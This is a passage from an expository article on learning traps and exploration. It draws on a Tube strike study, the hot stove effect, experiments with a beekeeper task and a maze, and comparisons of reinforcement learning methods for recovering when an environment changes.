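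Larcom and colleagues prefer the first definition because the others miss many affected people, such as those who had to avoid a closed interchange. But the first definition probably overstates the strike's effect, since commuters with flexible plans or a good alternative nearby are more likely to take a different journey both during a strike and in the following week. Commuters don't choose whether a station closes, so this flexibility is less likely to explain the result in the second row. Among people with fixed routines, perhaps 3% to 5% switched because of the strike. Some of them may have switched back later, as the data cover only the six working days after the strike.

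By the first definition, affected commuters saved about 20 seconds on an average trip of 32 minutes. Most of them had returned to their old route and saved nothing. If the whole gain came from the 5.4% who switched, they saved an average of about six minutes per trip.

The strike also made trips 4.5 minutes longer, or 18 minutes in total for someone who travelled both ways on both strike days. Saving 40 seconds a day, the group as a whole would make up that time in 27 working days. With the smaller saving from the station-closure comparison, it would take about twice as long.

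(These figures come from the working paper. The published study used data on nearly 100,000 commuters, according to Ormerod, in *Mind the gap*.)

### Why commuters had missed better routes

The trouble of looking for a better route seems too small to explain why commuters didn't look for one. Larcom and colleagues estimated that a trial was worth £380, by assuming that the average time saving would last four years and converting it into money with an earlier estimate of how commuting affects life satisfaction. A commuter who knew this would refuse to try the most promising alternative for a single day only if the trial cost more than £380. If the time saved were half as large, a trial would still be worth about £190.

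But the calculation assumes that commuters know what an average trial is worth. Someone who wrongly believes the alternatives are slower has no reason to test them. In the journal version, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) claimed more cautiously that search costs alone were unlikely to explain the behaviour.

The strike could also have replaced one habit with another, whether or not the new route was better. Larcom and colleagues think this is unlikely, because habits usually take much longer than two days to form and many commuters kept experimenting after the strike. One commuter who had always started from Sydenham tried a different station during the strike, alternated between the two for a while, and then settled on the new one.

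Poor information fits the data better as an explanation. Distances on the Underground map correspond only loosely to real ones, and commuters in areas where the map was more distorted were generally more likely to abandon their old journey after the strike. This result was weaker when travel time determined who counted as affected. The map also doesn't show train speeds, which range from 15 km/h on one line to 47 km/h on another. Among people who used a single line, those on slower lines seemed more likely to switch. But the sample was small, and when station closures determined who counted as affected, the difference could easily be due to chance.

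For the people who switched, the better route was like a shortcut that had opened unnoticed, because their daily experience gave them no sign that they could do better. The closure forced them to explore, which in theory some learners must do to notice improvements.

But commuters adapted to the closure itself much faster than the softmax agent in the corridor maze, which needed thousands of episodes. Commuters could look at a map, ask someone or follow the crowd, and most of those who travelled reached work by another route on the first day. One or two trips were then enough to change some people's routine.

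### The hot stove effect

Commuters may also avoid a good route because they tried it once, on a bad day. Denrell and March (2001) named this kind of error the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. A learner avoids an option after a bad experience, and so never gets the experience that would correct the mistake.

Suppose a commuter's usual route takes 30 minutes. A new one takes 20 minutes on four days out of five and 45 minutes on the fifth, for an average of 25. A commuter who judges the new route by a single trip has a one-in-five chance of rejecting it, and after rejecting it will go on believing it is slow. The opposite mistake corrects itself, because a commuter whose first trip on a usually slow route happens to be fast will take it again and soon learn that it is usually slow.

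The same asymmetry between overrated and underrated actions occurs in reinforcement learning, and it doesn't require the learner to avoid an action completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that sample a disliked option less often, as a softmax policy does.

Denrell and March offered the effect as an alternative explanation for why people and organisations seem to avoid risk and resist change. These people and organisations may have stopped collecting evidence about options that once went badly, without having any particular dislike of risk or change.

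The learner avoids the option that would correct its mistaken belief both in the hot stove effect and after an environment changes. In the hot stove effect, the belief is wrong from the beginning because of bad luck, whereas a change in the environment makes a previously correct belief wrong.

### Learning traps in the laboratory

The simplest version of the hot stove effect, with one unpredictable option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in experiments. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) found a stronger version in a task where nothing was random. In the study, 101 people played a beekeeper who visits hives and decides whether to harvest the honey. The bees differed in four features, such as markings (stripes or spots) and number of legs (two or six). Bees with one combination of two features were dangerous, and the other three-quarters were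 friendly. Harvesting earned 2 cents if the bees were friendly and cost 10 cents if they were dangerous, while avoiding a hive earned nothing.

A player might conclude from a few stings that all six-legged bees are dangerous, when only the striped ones are. Avoiding them all prevents further stings but also gives up a third of the available honey. The player never harvests from a spotted six-legged bee and so never discovers the mistake.

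One group of players learned what a bee was like only if they harvested. The other group also learned about the bees they had avoided. After 64 visits, Rich and Gureckis tested everyone without feedback:

| | Feedback only after harvesting | Feedback every time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct choices | 71.5% | 81.5% |
| Choices that fit a rule based on one feature | 83% | 74% |
| Estimated share of dangerous hives (true share: 25%) | 35.8% | 28.2% |

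The group with less feedback made more mistakes, and its choices fitted the oversimplified rule better. The difference in earnings wasn't statistically significant, partly because a few players with full feedback harvested from almost every hive.

These players also had less information overall, which could have been the problem. Rich and Gureckis tested this in a simulation. The simulated learner fell into the trap when it chose which bees to harvest from, but not when it received feedback equally often on randomly selected bees. The trap therefore came from the learner's control over its own data rather than from a shortage of data.

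The simulated learner also had to learn which features to ignore. Without this selective attention, it avoided the trap but took longer to learn which bees were dangerous. The closest parallel in AI is a neural network that generalises too broadly from narrow data, but a softmax policy with separate logits for every state can stall without generalising.

*The limits of learning* (Rich and Gureckis, 2018) reported that people still fell into these traps when the experimenters added measures that should have helped. Watching someone else seems to work better. In *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, Hayes, Young and colleagues gave 174 adults a similar bee task, and 32.2% ended the first phase using a one-feature rule. These people then watched another player's choices without seeing the results. The one-feature rule persisted in 93.3% of those who saw a player using it, while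 nearly 40% of those who saw the correct rule adopted it. The people who saw the correct rule also harvested from more kinds of bees afterwards, which gave them the feedback they had been missing.

The environment did not change during these experiments, but Hayes and colleagues cite other studies in which people in a trap often failed to notice important changes in rewards. They also describe an experiment by Liquin and Gopnik in which four- and five-year-olds explored more than adults and were less likely to fall into a trap.

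### Rats and people in a changing maze

Psychologists have studied how rats handle detours since Edward Tolman's experiments in the first half of the twentieth century. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) tested nine rats, 18 people and several kinds of reinforcement learning agent on the same maze. The rats walked through a real maze of 10 by 10 squares to find chocolate milk, and the people moved through a virtual copy to earn money. The goal was hidden but always in the same place. After the rats, people and agents had trained in the open maze, the researchers removed squares to block the direct route. They used 25 layouts in turn, with ten trials per layout and 45 seconds per trial.

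They compared the routes with those of three types of agent. A *model-free* agent learns the value of each action directly, as in Q-learning. A *model-based* agent learns a map and searches it for a route. The third type uses a *successor representation*, which stores how often the agent expects to visit each square in the future. It calculates the value of square $s$ as

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s')$$

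where $M(s,s')$ is the expected number of future visits to square $s'$, with later visits discounted, and $R(s')$ is the reward there. If the reward moves, the agent only has to update $R$. If a barrier moves, it has to relearn parts of $M$ by walking around, because $M$ records where its past behaviour led.

The model-free agents often stayed near the blocked route and failed when they had to move away from the goal to get around a barrier. They got worse over the ten trials, partly because the later starting points required longer routes. The successor agents made similar mistakes at first but learned to avoid dead ends after a few trials. The model-based agents reached the goal most often.

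Of the three types of agent, the successor agent was the best fit for 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials, and the model-free agent was the worst fit overall. In the first five trials of a new layout, people's paths were closer to those of the model-based agent, which suggests that they planned more when the maze was unfamiliar. On some layouts, both rats and people took a nearly ideal path on the first attempt.

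This makes a simple model-free learner a poor stand-in for an animal facing a closed path. But the experiment gave its subjects little chance to form habits, since the layout changed every ten trials. The results also combine detours and shortcuts, so they don't show how well rats or people notice a shortcut while an old route still works. In earlier studies that de Cothi and colleagues cite, rats often needed several exposures to a set of paths before switching to the best shortcut, and people sometimes failed to find shortcuts.

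### Frozen systems

Most deployed reinforcement learning systems can't adapt to a closure or a shortcut, because their developers stop training them before release. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) calls this practice "train-then-fix". Its examples include the Go program AlphaGo and controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. When performance drops too far, the developers retrain the system.

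Freezing a policy stops it from narrowing further, but also stops it from learning anything new. The policy still determines what data the system records in use. If its developers retrain it on those records, the loop continues, but it repeats with each release instead of each update. A route that the frozen policy never takes will be missing from the new training data.

Behdin and colleagues argue that a system should keep learning if it still receives a useful reward signal and its environment is too complex to master beforehand. They accept that some systems don't need this, such as a checkers program that has solved the game. In their simulation, a frozen policy for balancing a pendulum failed as friction built up in the joint, while one that kept learning continued to work. This is a good argument against freezing a policy forever, but adapting to a gradually rusting joint is easier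 than discovering a better route that the agent never tries.

### Systems that learn from live data

Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers, learned from its own users. Behdin and colleagues report that it handled more than 400 million requests a day. Because its training method was on-policy, the company released new versions throughout the day, and each cycle of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

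The system had become better at withholding unwanted suggestions. It made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and rejected fewer.

That is useful, but it could also produce a hot stove effect. If the system's first suggestions for a new programming library are poor and users reject them, it may stop making such suggestions and never learn that users would accept better ones. The acceptance rate wouldn't reveal this, because it counts only suggestions that users saw.

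Having many users helps, however. If every request offered the same choice, an action with a probability of one in a million would still occur about 400 times a day. But responses can still be similar when requests vary widely, just as adding randomness to the Atari games did little to help the passive agent in the tandem experiments.

In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that learned online how to match drivers with riders. Its decisions changed its own environment, because every match moved a driver to another part of the city. According to Behdin and colleagues, the system added more than $30 million a year in revenue and shortened waiting times. Lyft's team attributed these gains to the system's ability to adapt, but the revenue figure doesn't separate the benefit of continued learning from that of a better matching method.

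Lyft's team also wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before the full launch, they tested the algorithm by alternating between matching policies in live use. Unlike a frozen policy, one that keeps learning may behave differently a week after it was tested. Behdin and colleagues therefore recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy to take over if the learner behaves unexpectedly.

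## Trials of ways to restart exploration

Several methods help an agent recover faster once its old behaviour stops working. Some keep its choices varied all the time, and others make them vary again after a change. There is much less evidence that any of these methods helps an agent find a newly opened shortcut, and in the largest comparison, finding one earned the agent very little extra reward.

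### Keeping choices spread out

An entropy bonus stops a policy from narrowing indefinitely. If two routes differ in return by $D$ and the bonus has weight $\beta$, a softmax policy settles where the probability $p$ of the worse route satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{-D/\beta}$$

With $D=1$ and a typical weight of 0.01, the probability of taking the worse route is about $4\times10^{-44}$, so the bonus does almost nothing to keep the agent trying it. Keeping that probability at 0.1% requires a weight of about 0.145. But when one route is worse by only 0.1, an agent with that weight would take it a third of the time and lose an average of 0.033 per choice. Most of the reward lost to a strong bonus is lost in close decisions like this one.

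Raising the entropy bonus after a change can help even before the agent has tried the better route, because programs usually calculate entropy directly from the policy's probabilities. However, the bonus's gradient contains the same factor $p$, the probability of taking the better route, as the ordinary policy gradient. If that route is better by 0.9 and $p=0.001$, the logit gap closes at a rate proportional to $p(0.9+6.9\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the bonus weight. Compared with no bonus, a weight of 0.01 makes the gap close 8% faster, and a weight of 1 makes it close nearly nine times as fast.

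A minimum rate of random action makes an agent keep trying every alternative at a known frequency, however long it has trained. The agent also acts randomly where mistakes are dangerous. If a route runs beside lava for ten squares, an agent that picks one of four directions at random 10% of the time falls in on about 22% of its trips.

Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022), in *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make DQN more adaptable by varying its actions more. Their agents moved through an endless grid, with a reward of +1 for each green item and −1 for each red one, and at some point the rewards or the appearance of the world changed. Replacing ε-greedy action selection with softmax sampling didn't help. Soft Q-learning, which adds an entropy bonus to the value estimates, tended to do better than DQN after the world's appearance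 changed, but not as well as PPO.

### Bonuses for neglected actions

Another approach rewards the agent for trying what it has neglected. The simplest version counts visits to each state and adds a bonus to the reward, such as $1/\sqrt{N}$ on the $N$th visit. *Adaptive Variance for Changing Sparse-Reward Environments* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2019) points out that this bonus approaches zero in familiar places, so the agent has no incentive to check them again after a change. After 10,000 visits to a dead end, the bonus there is 0.01, and it doesn't rise when the dead end becomes the best route.

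An exploration bonus based on elapsed time, like the one in Dyna-Q+, grows until the agent tries the action again. A bonus based on prediction error shrinks as the agent learns what to expect and returns when the outcome differs from the prediction.

| Bonus based on | Familiar place, no change | Change not yet encountered | Change just encountered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of visits | Fades for good | Stays low | Stays low |
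| Time since last try | Grows until the next try | Keeps growing | Drops to zero, then grows |
| Prediction error | Fades | Stays low | Rises |

Only the time-based bonus sends an agent back to a familiar place when it has no evidence that the place has changed. A prediction-error bonus can help the agent investigate a barrier it has just hit, but not a shortcut that has opened out of sight.

Steinparz and colleagues tested a prediction-error bonus called the *intrinsic curiosity module* (ICM). One network predicts the agent's next observation, and another infers the agent's action from two successive observations. Both use the same learned encoding, which therefore tends to leave out random changes unrelated to the agent's actions. Otherwise, the agent might collect bonuses forever by watching something unpredictable, such as a flickering screen.

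In the hardest test, the colours of the items and the background changed every 500,000 steps. PPO failed completely under the new colours but recovered at once when the old ones returned, so it hadn't forgotten the task. With the curiosity bonus, it also adapted to the new colours. The policy network could evidently still learn, which counts against a permanent loss of plasticity. But the bonus adds a reward signal as well as more varied data, so the result doesn't prove that missing data was the whole problem.

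In this test, the curiosity bonus had a weight of 85% and the items 15%. Steinparz and colleagues found that with too little weight the bonus had no effect, and with too much the agent did nothing but explore. They ran each agent five times. They got very small p-values by comparing points along the learning curves, but those points aren't independent, so the p-values make the result look more certain than it is.

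PPO coped much better without a bonus when the rewards for red and green were swapped, especially if the swap was gradual. Both colours were equally common and easy to reach, so the agent probably always had examples of each.

### Detecting the change first

DQN failed after these reward swaps. It recovered from abrupt ones when Steinparz and colleagues restarted its random exploration at each change and gave it a smaller replay buffer. They made both adjustments together, so the recovery could be due to new data, faster removal of outdated data, or both. They also had to supply the times of the changes, which usually aren't available in practice.

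Lin and colleagues let the agent's own performance control its exploration. Their method adjusts $\sigma$, the spread of the bell curve from which an agent draws continuous actions. Suppose that only actions in a narrow target of width $w$, at distance $d$ from the mean, earn a reward of 1. The agent hits the target most often when $\sigma$ is about equal to $d$, because a narrower curve rarely reaches the target and a wider one spreads its tries too thinly. At that setting, the expected return $V$ is about $w/(4.13\,d)$, so the agent can choose

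$$\sigma = \frac{w}{4.13\,V}$$

without knowing how far away the target is. If its expected return halves, it doubles the spread of its actions. It learns $w$ during training.

In a simple test, actions between −10 and −1 earned a reward for the first 2,000 steps, and actions between 1 and 10 earned one afterwards. By the time the reward changed, ordinary policy gradient was trying only a narrow range of actions, so it stopped receiving rewards and learned nothing more. The adaptive version widened its range and recovered. The test is unusually clean evidence that a lack of data can prevent recovery, because the learner is little more than a mean and a spread, with no network that could lose plasticity and no buffer of outdated experience.

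Lin and colleagues then tested their method on four simulated control tasks, such as throwing a ball into a basket, and changed the physics or layout halfway through. Agents using the method did about as well as the others before the change, and afterwards recovered much faster than agents whose spread was fixed or learned in the ordinary way. A method that rewards the agent for learning about the environment's dynamics did equally well at catching a ball in a cup but was often unstable on the other tasks. In neural networks, however, a larger $\sigma$ also makes the gradients less noisy, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of missing data as well as the simple test does.

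Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, adjust the entropy bonus continuously. Their method watches the largest tenth of the critic's prediction errors and raises the bonus when they grow. In their analysis, the loss per round has the form

$$C_1\frac{\xi}{\lambda} + C_2\lambda$$

where $\xi$ is how much the best policy has shifted, $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The best weight is proportional to $\sqrt{\xi}$, so a shift four times as large calls for twice the bonus. The trade-off has the same shape as the earlier calculation of how often to probe.

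The researchers added the method to four algorithms and tested each on 12 tasks. After abrupt changes, average recovery time fell from 14.0% to 7.7% of the training run for SAC and from 12.1% to 8.4% for PPO. It also fell for the other two algorithms and on every task. The researchers saw no systematic drawback when the environment stayed the same.

The method often helped in unchanging tasks too. On a standard set of simulated robots, SAC's total return over training rose by 24% without changes and by 30% with abrupt changes. Much of the improvement in total return may therefore come from better general tuning of SAC's exploration. The shorter recovery times are better evidence that the method helps after a change.

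Vieira (2026), in *Endogenous Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Curiosity*, argues that exploration should increase only up to a point. Random variation in the agent's behaviour depends on a factor $I e^{-I/I_0}$, where $I$ is the mismatch between what the agent tends to do and what its situation allows. The factor peaks at $I=I_0$ and drops to about 9% of its peak at $5I_0$. The decline is meant to keep the agent's behaviour coherent, but it could suppress exploration after a very large change, when the agent may need it most.

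All these alarms work better for closed paths than for opened shortcuts, which don't trigger them. In the corridor maze, once the agent has settled on the side door, an alarm based on prediction errors stops when the critic learns to predict 0.3. Lin and colleagues' rule would keep the agent exploring, because it compares the return with the best one possible, assumed to be 1. If the side door were the best route left, though, the agent would keep losing reward to exploration indefinitely.

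### When the old policy still steers the search

Turning up exploration may achieve little if the old policy still decides where to look. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) examines this in AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches ahead and uses a neural network to choose which moves to examine. In the search, the exploration term for action $a$ has the form

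$$C\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)}$$

where $C$ sets the amount of exploration, $\pi(a)$ is the network's probability for the action, $N$ is the number of simulations so far, and $n(a)$ is how many of them tried the action. Suppose that the network gives the best action a probability of 0.1% and its estimated value is too low by enough to put it 0.5 behind the favourite. With $C=1$, the search first tries it after about 250,000 simulations. Doubling $C$ reduces this to about 62,500.

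If the search instead gave each of four actions equal weight, it would try the action after about four simulations. But it would follow so many branches that it couldn't look far ahead, and the network's outdated value estimates could still mislead it.

Resetting the network removes the old policy's influence but also erases everything useful the network has learned. Lin and colleagues compared their method with an agent that was given the exact time of the environment change and then started learning again from scratch. In many cases, that agent took longer to learn the changed task than the agent using their method took to adapt.

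A fresh network doesn't necessarily explore well either. Adamczyk (2025), in *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies*, shows that an untrained network without added randomness tends to move an agent in a nearly straight line at first, and repeats the same path whenever it starts from the same place. In a simulation with a barrier and a narrow hallway, such agents often missed the hallway. Drawing a new random network at every step made the agent wander, so it got through, but slowly. Agents that went straight first and wandered afterwards did better than agents that did only one or the other. The environment never changed in this simulation, so the results are only indirect evidence about resets.

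### Populations and archives

An *evolutionary algorithm* keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones and makes small random changes, or mutations, to the copies. The population starts out varied, but selection soon removes most of the variety. Suppose there are 100 candidates and each place in the next generation goes to the better of two picked at random. Without mutation, the expected share of the best candidate's descendants rises from 1% to more than 99% in nine generations, leaving the population with hardly more alternatives than a single agent has.

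One remedy is to replace some of the population with random newcomers in every generation. If 10 of the 100 candidates are newcomers and one random candidate in 1,000 takes a newly opened route, the first to take it will appear after about 100 generations. Newcomers are added whether or not the old solution fails, so they can find a shortcut that opens while it still works. They use a tenth of all evaluations, even if nothing ever changes.

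But a new candidate that takes the right corridor may still handle its turns badly and score worse than the well-optimized old solution. Selection then removes the new candidate before it can improve. Some algorithms prevent this by letting candidates compete only with others that behave similarly.

Raising the mutation rate after a change widens the search around the current solution. If a better solution lies five standard deviations away along one dimension, a mutation reaches it about once in 3.5 million tries. Doubling the standard deviation raises the chance to about one in 160. But larger mutations make it harder to refine a solution, so the algorithm has to reduce them later.

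An archive of earlier solutions makes it easy to return to one of them, which helps if the environment reverts to an earlier state or an abandoned route becomes useful again. But the archive contains no information about a corridor that no earlier solution used.

A single agent can also store several strategies. For the daily food-finding task, Madani and colleagues built agents that follow one strategy at a time but use every observation to update the memories of all their strategies. The agent switches when the current strategy fails or runs out of time. This works well when new barriers appear, but the agent never tries another strategy while the current one keeps succeeding within its time limit.

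Lin and colleagues note that when an agent keeps several separate value estimates, they tend to become nearly identical once the agent masters an unchanging task. The agent can then no longer use disagreement between the estimates as a reason to explore.

### Learning to search within an episode

An agent can also learn a general search method by training in many different environments. If it has a memory, it can then adapt within an episode, as language models do within an attempt.

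*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses a task in which an invisible path leads to a visible goal. Stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start. The path stays the same within an episode but changes between episodes. A good agent therefore retraces the steps it knows are safe, then tries a new one.

On a path with ten steps and three possible directions at each, an agent that remembers which moves made it fall finds the way after at most 20 falls. An agent that remembers nothing and guesses gets through about once in 59,000 attempts. Exploration helps here only if the agent remembers the results.

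This training depends on choosing the right environments. Lin and colleagues object that the number of possible combinations of changes grows exponentially and that some changes are impossible to anticipate. An agent will learn to recheck old dead ends only if they open often enough during training to make rechecking worthwhile. Still, the language models that practised on altered computer tasks improved on changes they hadn't seen, so the habit can carry over to some extent.

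Adding memory isn't enough by itself to restart exploration. When Steinparz and colleagues swapped the rewards during training, PPO using a network with memory learned much more slowly than ordinary PPO and was prone to overfitting.

### Comparing eleven agents on five changes

The most extensive comparison appears both in Balloch's thesis and in *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024). It tested plain PPO and ten versions with an added exploration method. Each agent first trained on one task, which then changed without warning. The grid-world tasks had ten runs per agent and the walking task had five. The main methods were:

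- *NoisyNets* adds random noise to the network's parameters.
- *RE3* rewards the agent for visiting a wide variety of states.
- *DIAYN* gives the policy a randomly chosen skill number in each episode and rewards it when another network can tell the skills apart by the states they visit. This is the closest of the ten to keeping a population of behaviours.
- *ICM* is the curiosity bonus that Steinparz and colleagues used.

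For four of the changes, the table gives the average number of steps, in millions, that agents needed to reach 95% of the best performance on the changed task. If not all runs reached that level, a percentage shows the share that did.

| Change | Plain PPO | NoisyNets | RE3 | DIAYN | ICM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A different key opens the door | 1.50 | 0.97 (89%) | 1.21 | 1.52 | 1.57 (89%) |
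| Walls turn into deadly lava | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2.56 (60%) | 0.96 (80%) | 0.90 (20%) | 3.65 (30%) | 7.58 (30%) |
| A walking robot's thighs double in length | 3.40 | 1.69 | 4.32 | 1.66 | 4.18 |

The averages leave out the runs that never recovered, which can make an unreliable method look fast. RE3 has the best time after safe lava became deadly, but this rests on about two runs in ten. NoisyNets was nearly as fast and recovered four times as often. (ICM's average there is longer than the 5 million steps listed for that phase, so the reported settings or times must be off.)

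Balloch concludes that randomness and explicit rewards for diversity helped most consistently, while methods with a separate goal, such as curiosity, tended to do worse. The NoisyNets results support the claim about randomness well, but the evidence for diversity is weaker. RE3's lead over plain PPO after the key change was small compared with the variation between runs, and RE3 was slower than plain PPO on the walking task.

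The best method also depended on the kind of task. NoisyNets and DIAYN recovered about twice as fast as plain PPO when the robot's legs changed. Balloch suggests that random variation works well in that task because the new best movements are close to the old ones. In a grid, turning left is a completely different action from turning right, so a policy can't switch from one to the other by small adjustments.

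Balloch attributes ICM's poor results to its encoding, which discards whatever the agent's actions don't explain and might therefore hide a change in the environment. Yet the same module helped PPO recover when the colours changed. The strength of the bonus may explain the difference. Balloch tuned the bonus weights on an unchanging grid-world task and got values of 0.01 or less, whereas Steinparz and colleagues used 0.85. The bonuses may be on different scales, so this explanation needs a direct test.

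Before the changes, the added exploration often did not slow learning. All ten methods learned the original key task at least as fast on average as plain PPO, which took 2.56 million steps. But DIAYN and another diversity method, RISE, took 3.44 and 3.14 million steps to learn a maze with deadly lava, compared with 1.70 million for plain PPO. *Is Exploration All You Need?* reports that in grid worlds, agents that learned the original task more slowly generally adapted faster. For the key change, the averages barely show this, with a correlation of about −0.15 across the eleven agents.

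These results suggest that a lack of varied data slowed recovery more often than it prevented recovery. Plain PPO recovered in every run from three of the changes in the table, with only the usual entropy bonus of 0.01. NoisyNets was faster, but noise in the parameters may also preserve plasticity, so better data may not fully explain its lead. RE3 tests the effect of data more directly because it changes only the reward, and its advantage was less consistent.

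When safe lava became deadly, most of the added methods did no better than plain PPO. The methods other than NoisyNets recovered in 34% of runs on average, compared with 60% for plain PPO. With ten runs per agent, much of this difference could be due to chance. Another possible explanation is that exploration had become more dangerous, because each step into the lava now ended the episode.

### The shortcut through the lava

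In the fifth change, deadly lava became safe and opened a shorter route to the goal, while the old route around it still worked. The agents kept the same exploration methods, so this is the kind of test missing from the neural-network experiments discussed earlier.

*Is Exploration All You Need?* reports that some agents never found the shortcut. RE3, DIAYN and RIDE, which rewards actions with large effects, did well. NoisyNets did poorly, and ICM and two other methods didn't find the shortcut consistently. The paper concludes that explicit diversity matters most for shortcuts, because random variation may reveal a shortcut but gives the agent no reason to investigate it.

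The numbers provide little support for this conclusion. For six of the eleven agents, including plain PPO and ICM, every run that reached the 95% standard did so after just two batches of data, probably by following the old route. Plain PPO scored 0.966 on a second measure, which averages an agent's final return before the change with its average return afterwards. Returns in these grids can't exceed 1, so PPO's old route must have earned at least 0.93, and the shortcut could add at most 0.07.

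On the same measure, DIAYN scored 0.970, RIDE 0.950 and RE3 0.937. None of the methods clearly beat plain PPO, but an agent could score well without using the shortcut. A better test would make the shortcut worth much more than the old route and report how many runs switched to it.

Balloch's thesis also compares plain PPO with two agents that learn models of their environment, with three runs per agent. DreamerV2 trains its policy on sequences generated by a neural network. WorldCloner learns explicit rules, such as which key opens a door. When an observation contradicts a rule, WorldCloner revises the rule and trains in simulation with the new version.

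DreamerV2 adapted fastest to the changed key, and both model-based agents, DreamerV2 and WorldCloner, adapted faster than PPO when safe lava became deadly. When deadly lava became safe, DreamerV2 never found the shortcut through it, but WorldCloner learned to use the shortcut faster than PPO did. WorldCloner had to step into the lava to discover that the rule had changed, but could then practise the new route without collecting many more real examples.

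DreamerV2's results resemble those of Dyna-Q, which also adapted when a path closed but missed a shortcut. Balloch argues that such agents collect most of their data in places their current policy visits, so their models become biased towards those places.
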